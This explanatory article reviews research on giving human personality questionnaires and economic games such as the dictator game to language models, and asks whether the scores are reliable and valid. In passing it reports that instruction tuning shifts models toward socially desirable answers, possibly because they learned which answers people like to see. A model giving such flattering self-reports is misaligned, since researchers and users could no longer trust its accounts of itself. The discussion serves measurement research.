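# Do human personality tests and economic games measure anything real in language models?

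## What these tests measure in people and what validity requires

Psychologists use personality questionnaires, and economists use small games about dividing money, to measure how people differ. Researchers now give the same questionnaires and games to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and often report the results as a model's personality, generosity or fairness. This work is called LLM psychometrics, after psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly. Researchers in the field still disagree about whether the scores capture real patterns in a model or are a sophisticated imitation of the text it learned from, according to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

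A model might agree with the statement "I sympathize with others' feelings" and then, when told it has 100 dollars to share with a stranger, give away 50. Neither the money nor the stranger is real. If a person did this, a psychologist would count the first answer toward agreeableness, and an economist would record a gift well above the human average. For the model, the responses show at least that these prompts led to these outputs on this occasion. Concluding that the model is kind, or even making a decent guess about what it will do tomorrow on another task, takes several more steps. The people who built the tests for humans had to take those steps too.

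### The instruments

In a trait questionnaire, respondents rate short statements about themselves, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The tester averages the ratings for each trait, reversing the scale for statements where agreement means less of the trait. The most widely used set of traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores depend on self-report, and psychologists read them as signs of lasting tendencies rather than passing states such as a bad mood.

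In economic games, people make choices instead. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Somebody who cared only about money would keep all of it, but in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a re-analysis that found Engel's results robust, except on what happens when dictators may also take money from the other player.

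The ultimatum game adds a veto. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer about 40% on average and responders reject about 16% of positive offers. An offer is weak evidence of kindness, since a selfish proposer also has good reason to avoid rejection. A rejection is more informative, because the responder gives up money to refuse an unfair split.

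Even the simpler dictator game has no agreed reading. Some researchers take the gift as a sign of altruism and others as a sign of fairness, as McAuliffe (2018) points out. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out an account that needs neither: people know a norm of splitting equally, and falling short of it feels bad. In a simplified form, the player's satisfaction is

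u = x − γ(c − c*)²

where x is the money the player keeps, c is the gift, c* is the gift the norm asks for, and γ is the strength of the player's wish to follow norms. (The second term disappears once the gift reaches the norm.) Put in 100 dollars and a norm of 50, and the gift that makes u as large as possible is 50 − 1/(2γ). A player with a γ of about 0.023 gives 28 dollars, the human average. A player with a γ below 0.01 gives nothing, and one with a very large γ gives almost exactly half. Nothing in the formula refers to how the other player fares. So half is what a person would give who knows the rule and obeys it, whether or not they care about the stranger, and half is what the model gave.

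Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own. Respondents choose repeatedly between ways of allocating money to themselves and another person, and the tester converts their choices into an angle, which is larger when they give more weight to the other person's payoff. In people, SVO is correlated with giving. *Measuring altruistic behavior in surveys* reports an all-or-nothing dictator game in a random sample of 1,964 people in the Netherlands. Only 5.7% gave their money away, but generosity rose with prosocial value orientation, age, education, income and trust.

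### Reliability and validity

Each of these tests is meant to measure a *construct*, an unobserved property such as extraversion or concern for others. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect that property rather than something else. For example, an extraversion questionnaire has construct validity if people score high because they are outgoing, not because they tend to agree with statements.

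Reliability, a more modest requirement, is the share of the variation in scores that is systematic rather than noise. One check is internal consistency, or how strongly the items of one test agree with each other. For example, people who say they love parties should also tend to say they enjoy meeting strangers. Researchers often report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items agree more closely. Another check is test-retest stability, or how closely scores agree when the same respondent takes the test again. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives a correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for a well-established Big Five questionnaire. Lin adds a check that matters a great deal for models, which is whether two wordings of the same question produce the same score.

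An unreliable test cannot be of much use, because its correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest observable correlation is about 0.63, even if the underlying link is perfect.

A test can be highly reliable and still invalid, because repetition removes only random error. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer placed in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but that reading provides almost no information about how hot the water is. Similarly, a respondent who ticks "agree" for every item will get the same score next week, but the score will reflect only the habit of ticking "agree", not the trait the test is meant to measure.

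Evidence for validity has to come from outside the test. Convergent validity is the agreement between different measures of the same construct. For example, people who call themselves extraverted should also seem extraverted to their friends. Such measures don't always agree. Ewing, Smith and Mares gave 447 adults three questionnaires and four behavioural tasks meant to measure prosocial behaviour. Only the dictator game and the social value orientation (SVO) task showed significant associations with self-reported empathic concern. Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and separately measured behaviour, such as between an extraversion score and the number of strangers a person talks to at a party.

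Validity also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same construct in the same way in different groups. A reasoning test full of questions about cricket would lack this, since it would favour people from countries that play the game. Ye and colleagues raise a more basic concern about language models, that "personality" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

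Lin, following Borsboom and colleagues, holds that a measure is valid only if the property exists in the thing measured and changes in the property cause changes in the score. The first condition is usually safe to assume for people. It isn't for a model that agrees with "I worry about the future", since worry in people presupposes a lasting self and something to lose. Ye and colleagues use a less demanding standard, defining a construct in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about an inner state behind it. That is defensible, but it makes prediction more important. If "agreeable" only names a pattern of answers, the word is useful when the pattern also appears outside the questionnaire.

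### How well the tests predict behaviour in people

Personality tests predict human behaviour more weakly than many people expect, and it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel suggested the term "personality coefficient" for the correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 that studies repeatedly found between trait scores and behaviour. Psychologists argued for years over whether traits that predict behaviour so weakly were a useful concept, and eventually agreed that they were. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an even lower figure, saying that the correlation between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceeds about 0.20.

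If agreeableness has a correlation of 0.20 with how much people help in a particular situation, and both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for agreeableness has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for helping. The chance would be 50% if the two were unrelated.

Intentions predict behaviour better than general traits do. The Theory of Planned Behaviour, a model from social psychology, asks people whether they intend to do one specific thing and then checks whether they did it. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, found an average correlation of 0.47 over 48 tests, which raises the 56% to about 66%. The gain comes largely from asking about the same behaviour that is later measured. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with an item about intending to flip cards carefully in a particular card game,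 which, as expected, is more informative about behaviour in that game.

The 0.47 probably slightly overstates how well self-reports predict behaviour, because in many of the studies people also reported the behaviour themselves. Armitage and Conner found that intention and perceived control together correlated at 0.55 with self-reported behaviour but at 0.44 with behaviour measured by observation or from records. Tests on models generally use behaviour that the researcher observes, so 0.44 is the fairer comparison.

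By these standards, if a model's agreeableness score correlated at 0.15 with its helpfulness on one task, the test would predict behaviour about as well as it does in people. A correlation of zero would fall short of that. Human correlations are calculated across many people, but a model is a single respondent, so researchers have to create the variation themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues, for instance, ran each of their models under 54 combinations of settings and instructions and correlated scores with behaviour across those combinations. The human figures are therefore a rough benchmark for that kind of correlation.

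### Do the games predict conduct outside the laboratory?

Economists have also long argued about whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. Levitt and List opened the debate in 2007 with six reasons for doubt: experimenters are watching, choices are not truly anonymous, context matters and experimenters cannot fully control it, the stakes differ from real ones, the participants differ from the people who make such choices in real life, and the game restricts what people can do and for how long.

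The economist Colin Camerer answered them in 2011. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), he argued that the main purpose of a laboratory experiment is not to generalise to a particular field setting, that most of the listed problems are not unique to laboratories, and that laboratory and field results often agree quite well where people have compared them. Benz and Meier, for example, had found that prosocial behaviour in experiments correlates with behaviour in the field. Al-Ubaydli and List replied in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody could draw strong conclusions until there were more field experiments to bridge the gap between the laboratory and the field.

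The most systematic test of whether economic games predict behaviour outside the laboratory found little evidence that they do. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, brought the same people in on three days of one week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about helpful things they had done. On the second, they played seven games, one of which paid real money. On the third, as they left the laboratory, they encountered one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody. Of forty correlations between games and field behaviour, one was statistically significant, according to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, and none survived a correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two in forty at the usual threshold. The published version, Galizzi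 and Navarro-Martínez (2019), *On the external validity of social preference games*, added a meta-analysis of earlier work, in which the average correlation was 0.14 and 39.7% of the correlations were significant.

A later experiment suggests why. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, had students play a version of the dictator game. Days later, they paid the students 15 euros in small notes and coins and had them walk past a charity collector on their way out. In the standard version of the game, students gave away 1.38 of 5 euros on average, close to Engel's 28%, and the gift correlated at 0.21 with what they later gave the collector. When the researchers made the game more like that encounter, with a charity as the recipient, money the players had earned, and a face-to-face request, the correlation reached 0.65. Most of the increase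 came when players had earned the money.

But the improved game was good at predicting only one behaviour, giving coins to a collector. It correlated at 0.03 with the students' interest in volunteering, which the researchers measured by email a few weeks later. The two field behaviours correlated with each other at 0.02. If they are unrelated, it is hard to see what single "altruism" a game could be measuring. The Big Five did no better in the same study, with no correlation above 0.15 in size.

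Whether social preference games predict behavior in the real world remains "largely unresolved", according to *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025). This is partly because researchers never agreed on what the games should predict. Across 52 papers in leading economics journals, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla counted 46 different real-world settings that had been linked to the games. With so many settings, anyone can blame a missing correlation on the wrong setting, and explain a correlation that does appear with an analogy made up afterwards.

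The money in the opening case was imaginary, but that matters less than it might seem, at least in people. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, had 1,195 people divide a pound that was real for some and hypothetical for others, and found no significant difference in average giving. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) found, among students in Tehran, that answers to hypothetical versions of such games predicted play in the real ones, while general self-descriptions did not. However, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, a later version of the pound experiment, reports that many people who read standard hypothetical instructions still expected to get paid, so some of them may have thought they were dividing real money.

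### Testing a model, and what for

Testing a language model involves choices that don't arise when testing people. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The *temperature* setting controls how the software picks from those probabilities. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. A *persona prompt* tells the model to answer as a particular character, such as a shy 50-year-old accountant. A *default model* is a model without a persona prompt.

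These settings alone can produce good-looking statistics. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answers to the same questionnaire every time, so its test-retest stability is close to perfect. Lin points out that this may be the setting least like ordinary use. At higher temperatures, a researcher can quickly collect a thousand different answer sheets, but they all come from one model. Treating them as a thousand independent participants makes the results look far more certain than they are.

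The choice of prompt also depends on the researcher's aim. Some researchers want to *simulate people*. They give the model personas and check whether its answers match those of the real population, perhaps to try out a survey before paying for one. Others want to *describe the model* itself. A result can be useful for one aim and not the other. If a model plays a thousand different Britons and gives away 28% on average, with the right spread, it has simulated them well, but that is little evidence of how it would divide a budget between two departments when a manager asks it to. A model that gives half every time when it has no persona is a poor simulation of people, but it might still have a stable disposition to split things evenly. Comparing its answers with human averages can't show whether it does.

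## Personality questionnaires and whether human traits appear in the answers

Language models learn from text written by many people, and people's writing reveals something of their personalities, so models might plausibly pick up traits along with grammar and facts. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) started from this assumption in *AI Psychometrics* and proposed using standard questionnaires to detect such traits, though they used the word "traits" metaphorically.

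Researchers disagree about whether personality questionnaires detect human traits in language models. Some report scores that meet or exceed the standards for human tests, while others report that human traits don't appear in the answers at all. Much of the disagreement arises because studies differ in what changes from one completed questionnaire to the next.

### From a statement to a score

A model receives a questionnaire item as a prompt with several parts. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from a short character description, a phrase such as "Thinking about the statement", the statement itself, and an explanation of the scale, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

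The tester has to choose between a fresh conversation for every item and one long conversation for the whole questionnaire. People see all the items together and remember what they answered, so the long conversation is closer to the human procedure. But if a model's earlier answers are in the prompt, it may just continue their pattern, and models often perform worse on long prompts. Serapio-García and colleagues used a fresh conversation for every item for these reasons.

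The tester can let the model write its answer and look for a number in the text, but sometimes the model refuses or writes something else. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, discarded such responses. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, recorded them as a 3, the middle of the scale, so refusals counted as neutral opinions.

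Instead of having the model write an answer, the tester can look at the probabilities it computes for "1" to "5" as the next token. Serapio-García and colleagues did this and took the most likely number. This method always produces an answer, even where the model would have written a refusal. It also hides near-ties. If "4" has a probability of 0.40 and "3" has 0.38, the tester records a 4. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that written answers might give a more realistic picture, since people use models to write text.

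Models' answers are scored the same way as people's. For extraversion, a rating of 4 on a *forward-keyed* item such as "I am talkative" counts as 4, and a rating of 2 on a *reverse-keyed* item such as "I am quiet" also counts as 4.

The kind of model answering also matters. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and respond in ways people prefer. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind used in chatbots.

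### The case for validity

Serapio-García and colleagues had each model answer in the role of 50 different characters, so that the answers would have the variation that correlations need. They took the characters' short self-descriptions from an existing collection of dialogues. One character works in an animal shelter, loves mushroom ravioli and has never met their father. Combining the 50 descriptions with five wordings of the instruction and five of the scale gave 1,250 profiles. Answering 419 items under each profile produced 523,750 answers from each model.

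The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, the newest of which was GPT-4o, from 2024. The items came from two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and from tests of related matters such as mood, aggression, values and creativity.

The larger instruction-tuned models answered consistently, both within the long questionnaire and between the two questionnaires. GPT-4o's Cronbach's alpha on the long questionnaire was between 0.95 and 0.97 for every trait. Its scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, as did those of Flan-PaLM 540B, an instruction-tuned Google model. Base models failed on both measures. The base version of Llama 2 70B had alphas from −0.63 to 0.07 and an average correlation of zero between the questionnaires, while the chat version had alphas from 0.81 to 0.93 and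 a correlation of 0.80.

Scores from the two questionnaires should agree much more for the same trait than for different traits, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. Even in the best models, the traits were far from separate. In GPT-4o, correlations between different traits averaged 0.42 in absolute value, compared with 0.90 for matching traits. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the averages were 0.55 and 0.84, a gap too small to meet the researchers' own standard.

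The scores also correlated with scores on other tests roughly as they do in people. In the larger models, more agreeable characters reported less aggression, and more open characters reported more creativity.

In a second experiment, the researchers added trait adjectives to the character descriptions in the prompt, such as "talkative" and "bold" for high extraversion, and used words like "a bit" or "extremely" to set one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the average rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the score was at least 0.80. In Flan-PaLM 540B, moving from the lowest to the highest level shifted the typical score by 3.67 points, out of a possible 4.

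To test whether the questionnaire scores matched anything besides other questionnaires, the researchers had four of the models write social media posts as the same characters, and used separate software to estimate the characters' personalities from the posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people in an earlier study.

The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, concludes that measurements of personality in the outputs of some models are reliable and valid under specific prompting configurations. Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, makes a broader claim, describing the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots. The evidence for validity comes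 from characters that the models played, but readers of the announcement could easily think the study had measured the personality of ChatGPT as people ordinarily use it.

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), a test clinicians use to assess psychological disorders. Respondents mark 567 statements true or false. The paper argues that the test suits models well because the purpose of its statements is less obvious than in a Big Five questionnaire, so it is harder to tell which answer looks good.

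In one study, researchers gave each of 41 models 100 everyday characters to play, then added sentences describing a particular problem at different strengths. An obsessive character, for example, counts things compulsively, saves unimportant objects and can't control intrusive thoughts. In large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, strong descriptions moved the score in the expected direction 98 to 100% of the time, and descriptions of the opposite tendency did so 95 to 97% of the time. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was mostly around 0.8, as in people.

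The MMPI has built-in checks for careless or distorted answering. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96% of the statements, so a check for indiscriminate agreement flagged it and the researchers left it out. Most Big Five questionnaires have no such check.

### Looking for human factors in the answers

Averaging the items for a trait assumes that they belong together. Factor analysis is the standard way to test that assumption. It tries to explain the correlations between many items with a small number of unobserved variables, or factors. For two factors, it treats the answer to an item as

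x = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + ε

where F₁ and F₂ are the respondent's positions on the factors, the *loadings* λ₁ and λ₂ show how strongly the item depends on each, and ε is everything else, including noise. If two items load on the same factor at 0.8 and 0.7 and on nothing else, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In an *exploratory* analysis, the researcher estimates all the loadings from the data and looks at which items group together. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor, and then checks how well the correlations this implies match the real ones. A common measure of the match, the comparative fit index (CFI), is at most 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

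When people take personality questionnaires, their answers to items about being sociable mostly group together, separately from their answers to items about worrying or keeping a tidy desk. This grouping is a large part of why psychologists describe personality with five traits rather than many more.

The most favourable attempt to find such groups in a model's answers started from a list of adjectives rather than a questionnaire. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) repeated a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. That study led to HEXACO, a set of six traits that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. The 2025 version replaced the people with 310 characters. GPT-4 wrote each character a biography, with a job, hobbies and some facts about personality, and then rated the adjectives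 in character.

The factors partly matched those found in humans. With six factors, three were coherent (alphas of 0.91 to 0.97) and resembled honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, although they mostly captured the negative ends, such as dishonesty. The other three had negative alphas, meaning that their items tended to correlate negatively with each other. Factors resembling conscientiousness and emotionality appeared only when the researchers allowed a seventh. Even the closest match was loose, scoring 0.15 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between its leading adjectives and those from the human study.

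The characters were also more uniform than people. The strongest loadings reached 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study. All 310 characters gave identical ratings for seven adjectives, including "murderous", "sadistic" and "illiterate". Mercer and colleagues suspect that safety training caused the identical ratings, which would explain most of the seven but not "illiterate".

Sühr and colleagues found even less structure. They gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, using 100 character descriptions. In people, the items form five fairly clean blocks, and reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction to forward-keyed ones. None of the models produced these blocks, whether each item had a fresh conversation or all the items were in one long conversation. Only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

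Sühr and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to the default versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They compared the average score from forward-keyed items with the average from reverse-keyed items, after reversing the scale for the latter. The two should be about equal for a consistent respondent, and in a sample of over a million people the average difference was close to zero. The difference was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, because the models tended to agree with statements that contradict each other.

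The confirmatory results need careful interpretation, because people's answers to these questionnaires don't meet the usual standard of fit either. When Sühr and colleagues assumed a single factor for each trait, the average fit (CFI) was 0.78 for GPT-4's answers in the long conversation and 0.79 for people's. When they split each trait into the three narrower parts that the questionnaire's designers intended, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, the human fit rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.55. So GPT-4's answers lacked the finer structure that human answers have.

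The same answers had excellent alphas, 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2. This may look like a contradiction, but alpha can be high when a scale mixes quite different things. Take a 60-item scale in which 30 items measure one trait and 30 measure another, completely unrelated one. If items correlate at 0.5 within each half and at zero across the halves, alpha is 0.95. Long scales are especially forgiving. With 60 items, an average correlation of only 0.10 is enough for an alpha of 0.87. The long questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used has 60 items per trait, so its high alphas say little about whether each trait is one thing. (They did report other reliability measures as well, and warned that alpha rises with the number of items.)

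Peereboom and colleagues looked for factors in the answers of default models. They collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4, varying only the temperature, and compared the answers with those of 365 people. The newer version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, the human answers fitted the six expected traits only moderately well (a CFI of 0.75). The analysis failed for the two remaining models, producing impossible correlations above 1 for one and never reaching a solution for the other.

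They also gave a questionnaire about dark traits, with statements like "I enjoy seeing people hurt". The models' answers weren't suitable for factor analysis, which suggests that they shared no common factor. A researcher who only averaged the items would still have got a psychopathy score for each model and could have compared it with the human average.

This study treated each model as a population and each completed questionnaire as a member of it, a weakness the paper partly acknowledges. The questionnaires differed only because the model's answers were sampled randomly, so the exercise was more like asking one person the same questions 400 times. The Big Five describe how people differ from each other, and there is no strong reason to expect small fluctuations in one respondent's answers to follow the same pattern. The failure to find that pattern therefore shows that repeated runs of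 one model can't stand in for a sample of people, but it is weaker evidence about whether models differ from each other in human-like ways.

### How models differ from each other

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 language models from 49 families. They first examined five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning whether the items are a sensible sample of what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. The original human items didn't pass. An item about parties, for example, has no clear meaning for a system that doesn't attend them. Versions adapted for language models could pass.

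They then gave the best questionnaire to all the models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. If that is the share for a single completed questionnaire, the correlation between its score and any other difference between models can't exceed √0.03, or about 0.17. Averaging scores over many runs could raise this limit, but only to the extent that the remaining variation is noise that averages out.

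A small share doesn't by itself prove that the test is faulty, because the models may be alike. An accurate bathroom scale would find almost no differences among people who all weigh 70 kilos, and developers train chatbots towards a similar sort of helpful assistant. Stronger evidence against the test is that four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Scores on one of these traits therefore account for about 85% of the variation in another, so a table that lists them separately mostly repeats one number. In people, the Big Five are only weakly correlated.

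Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning consistently shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. Serapio-García and colleagues had found the same shift in Llama 2 and Mixtral, whose tuned versions scored higher on the four desirable traits and lower on neuroticism. Lin describes how this could make different traits look like one. If a model agrees with nearly everything that sounds good, its scores on items from different traits rise and fall together, which raises alpha.

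The shift towards higher agreeableness might reflect a real change, because training a model to be helpful might make it more considerate. Or the training might only have taught it which answers people like to see. The questionnaire answers would be the same either way, so only the model's behaviour outside the questionnaire could show which happened.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, asked how models differ, if not in the human traits. They gave 45 questionnaires on personality, empathy, values, well-being and other topics to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main condition, the prompt did not specify who was answering, so the models were tested in their default state.

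The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and then found the single dimension that captured the most variation in those scores. It captured 47.1%, and the next dimension captured 12.0%. In absolute value, the main dimension's correlation was 0.946 with the empathy questionnaire score and 0.938 with the mindfulness questionnaire score. These correlations are so high that the empathy and mindfulness scores must also correlate with each other at 0.77 or more in absolute value, even though the questionnaires are named for different traits.

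Plisiecki and colleagues call this the Pinocchio dimension because it seems to partly reflect how readily a model claims to have an inner life. One model may respond to "I often feel sad" as a person would, while another may disagree on the grounds that it has no feelings. That difference would affect scores for empathy, anxiety and mindfulness at once.

They gave two kinds of evidence for this reading. First, they asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed with each other much less on some items, including ones about mental images, inner speech and empathy. A score built from those items correlated with the main dimension at 0.864. Second, they had three psychology interns rate about 300 items without seeing any model's answers. Models that agreed more with items about inner life tended to be higher on the dimension, while those that agreed more with socially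 desirable items tended to be lower. The second association was stronger.

The researchers say this interpretation is incomplete. Six rated properties of the items, including these two, together explained 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the dimension. Reducing each questionnaire to a single score also hides any smaller differences within it, which for a Big Five questionnaire could include differences between the traits. But the dimension doesn't seem to reflect a style shared by all of a company's models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52, near the top of the range, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, near the bottom.

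The 47.1% is compatible with the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found. Plisiecki and colleagues rescaled every questionnaire so that models varied equally on each, and their figure describes the pattern of differences between models. The 3% measures the size of such differences relative to everything else that affects a score.

### Why both sides can be right

A test's reliability depends on the group of respondents who take it. The more the respondents differ from each other, the smaller the share of variation in their scores that comes from noise, so the same test can be excellent in one group and useless in another.

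As a hypothetical example, suppose that noise in an agreeableness score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If a model plays characters ranging from saints to bullies, their scores might have a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a reliability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If the respondents are default chatbots whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.20, even though the items and the noise are the same.

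Serapio-García and colleagues and Vasiliuk and colleagues used prompts to create large differences between characters, and the tests detected them. Zierahn and colleagues compared models with each other and found little variation along human traits. Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied their answers when given different character descriptions, but without descriptions they gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1. High reliability in a study with characters therefore doesn't show that a test is reliable for the default model, and it can't support a table that ranks default chatbots by extraversion.

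However, this doesn't explain everything, because Sühr and colleagues also used characters, with descriptions taken from Serapio-García and colleagues, and both teams tested GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B. But Sühr and colleagues found no valid measurements in any of their models, while Serapio-García and colleagues found them in some of theirs, though not in GPT-3.5, whose traits overlapped too much. One reason is that the two teams applied different standards. Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether scores agreed with other scores in the expected way, while Sühr and colleagues tested whether individual items grouped as they do in people.

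Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on factor analysis. They were using existing tests, not building new ones. They considered the structure of the items unimportant as long as the trait scores behaved properly. And their 1,250 profiles reused the same 50 descriptions with different instructions, which isn't enough independent variation for a factor analysis. The third reason is a good one, but it also applies to the correlations between questionnaires. If the 1,250 profiles are closer to 50 characters, those correlations rest on far fewer independent cases than the reported sample size implies.

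An exploratory factor analysis, reported with heavy caveats, fits the idea that the human pattern is partly there. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72% of items loaded on the trait they belong to. In Llama 2-Chat 7B and the instruction-tuned Mixtral, fewer than 45% did. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, the factor closest to extraversion correlated at only 0.19 with the ordinary extraversion score, so it is unlikely that the test measured extraversion cleanly. Given the better results for the larger models, it is also unclear whether the 2023 failures would recur when today's models play characters. There is less doubt about default models, because the 2026 studies covered far more systems.

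### When the prompt supplies the trait

In the studies that shaped models' personalities, the prompt might describe a character as extraverted, energetic and talkative. The model then rates the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative". It would be odd for the model to disagree, so its agreement may not show that the questionnaire measures anything.

In one sense, the questionnaire does measure something real. Lin adopts a causal view of validity, in which changing a property should change the score. If the property is how extraverted the model makes this character, then the adjectives in the prompt change the property and the score follows. A questionnaire should give different results for a hermit and a party host. The scores also tracked small differences in the level of a trait the prompt described, and in at least one Google model they stayed fairly steady for traits the prompt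 didn't mention. A general habit of giving nice or nasty answers would not be enough to produce this pattern.

But we learn very little from the score that we couldn't have learned by reading the prompt. An actor who understands the script can play a miser convincingly without being stingy. The MMPI results support this reading, because base models got the direction of the shifts right only about 4 percentage points less often than instruction-tuned ones. A base model continues text, and "true" is a likely continuation when a statement about compulsive habits follows a description of somebody who counts things compulsively.

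The link between questionnaire scores and social media posts has the same problem, since the prompt influenced both. Scores correlated with the trait level set in the prompt at 0.80 or more in most models, and posts correlated with it at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. If those two correlations were 0.90 and 0.75, and only the prompt connected the scores with the posts, scores and posts would still correlate at 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68. The study found 0.67. The comparison is rough, because the correlations with the prompt come from the 450 profiles aimed at each trait and the 0.67 comes from all 2,250. Still, we would expect a correlation of about that size if the model were just following its instructions in both tasks. The human figure of 0.38 isn't a fair comparison, because nobody told those people what personality to have before they wrote their posts.

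The first experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues is more interesting because its descriptions contained no trait adjectives. The model had to infer hundreds of consistent answers from details such as mushroom ravioli and an animal shelter. Some descriptions made this easy, such as that of a 32-year-old who lives with their parents and plays video games all day. Even so, the model must have learned a lot about which characteristics go together in people, or at least in what people write about each other. The same knowledge could explain the factors that Mercer and colleagues found, since GPT-4 both wrote the biographies and rated the adjectives. The scores in these cases reflect the model's picture of a character.

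A stricter test would keep the description fixed. If ten runs of the same character gave slightly different extraversion scores, and the higher-scoring runs also produced more outgoing posts, the questionnaire would have measured something that the prompt didn't already contain. Someone who only wants a customer service bot to sound patient can use a questionnaire to help check that the prompt worked, but reading some of the bot's replies to angry customers would be more direct.

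## How response bias produces a personality score

A person who ticks "agree" for everything will look extraverted on a test made up of statements like "I love large parties" and introverted on one made up of statements like "I keep to myself". Some people tend to disagree instead. Psychologists call either habit a response bias, which is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says.

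*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) estimates that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between default models on a standard Big Five questionnaire, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people.

### Separating the trait from the bias

The method relies on reverse-keyed items. A trait moves the answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing moves both up. Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to an item as

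x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the respondent's bias and ε is noise. A positive b is a tendency to agree, and a negative b is a tendency to disagree.

Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's mean answers to forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R) are then

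F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. So half the difference gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

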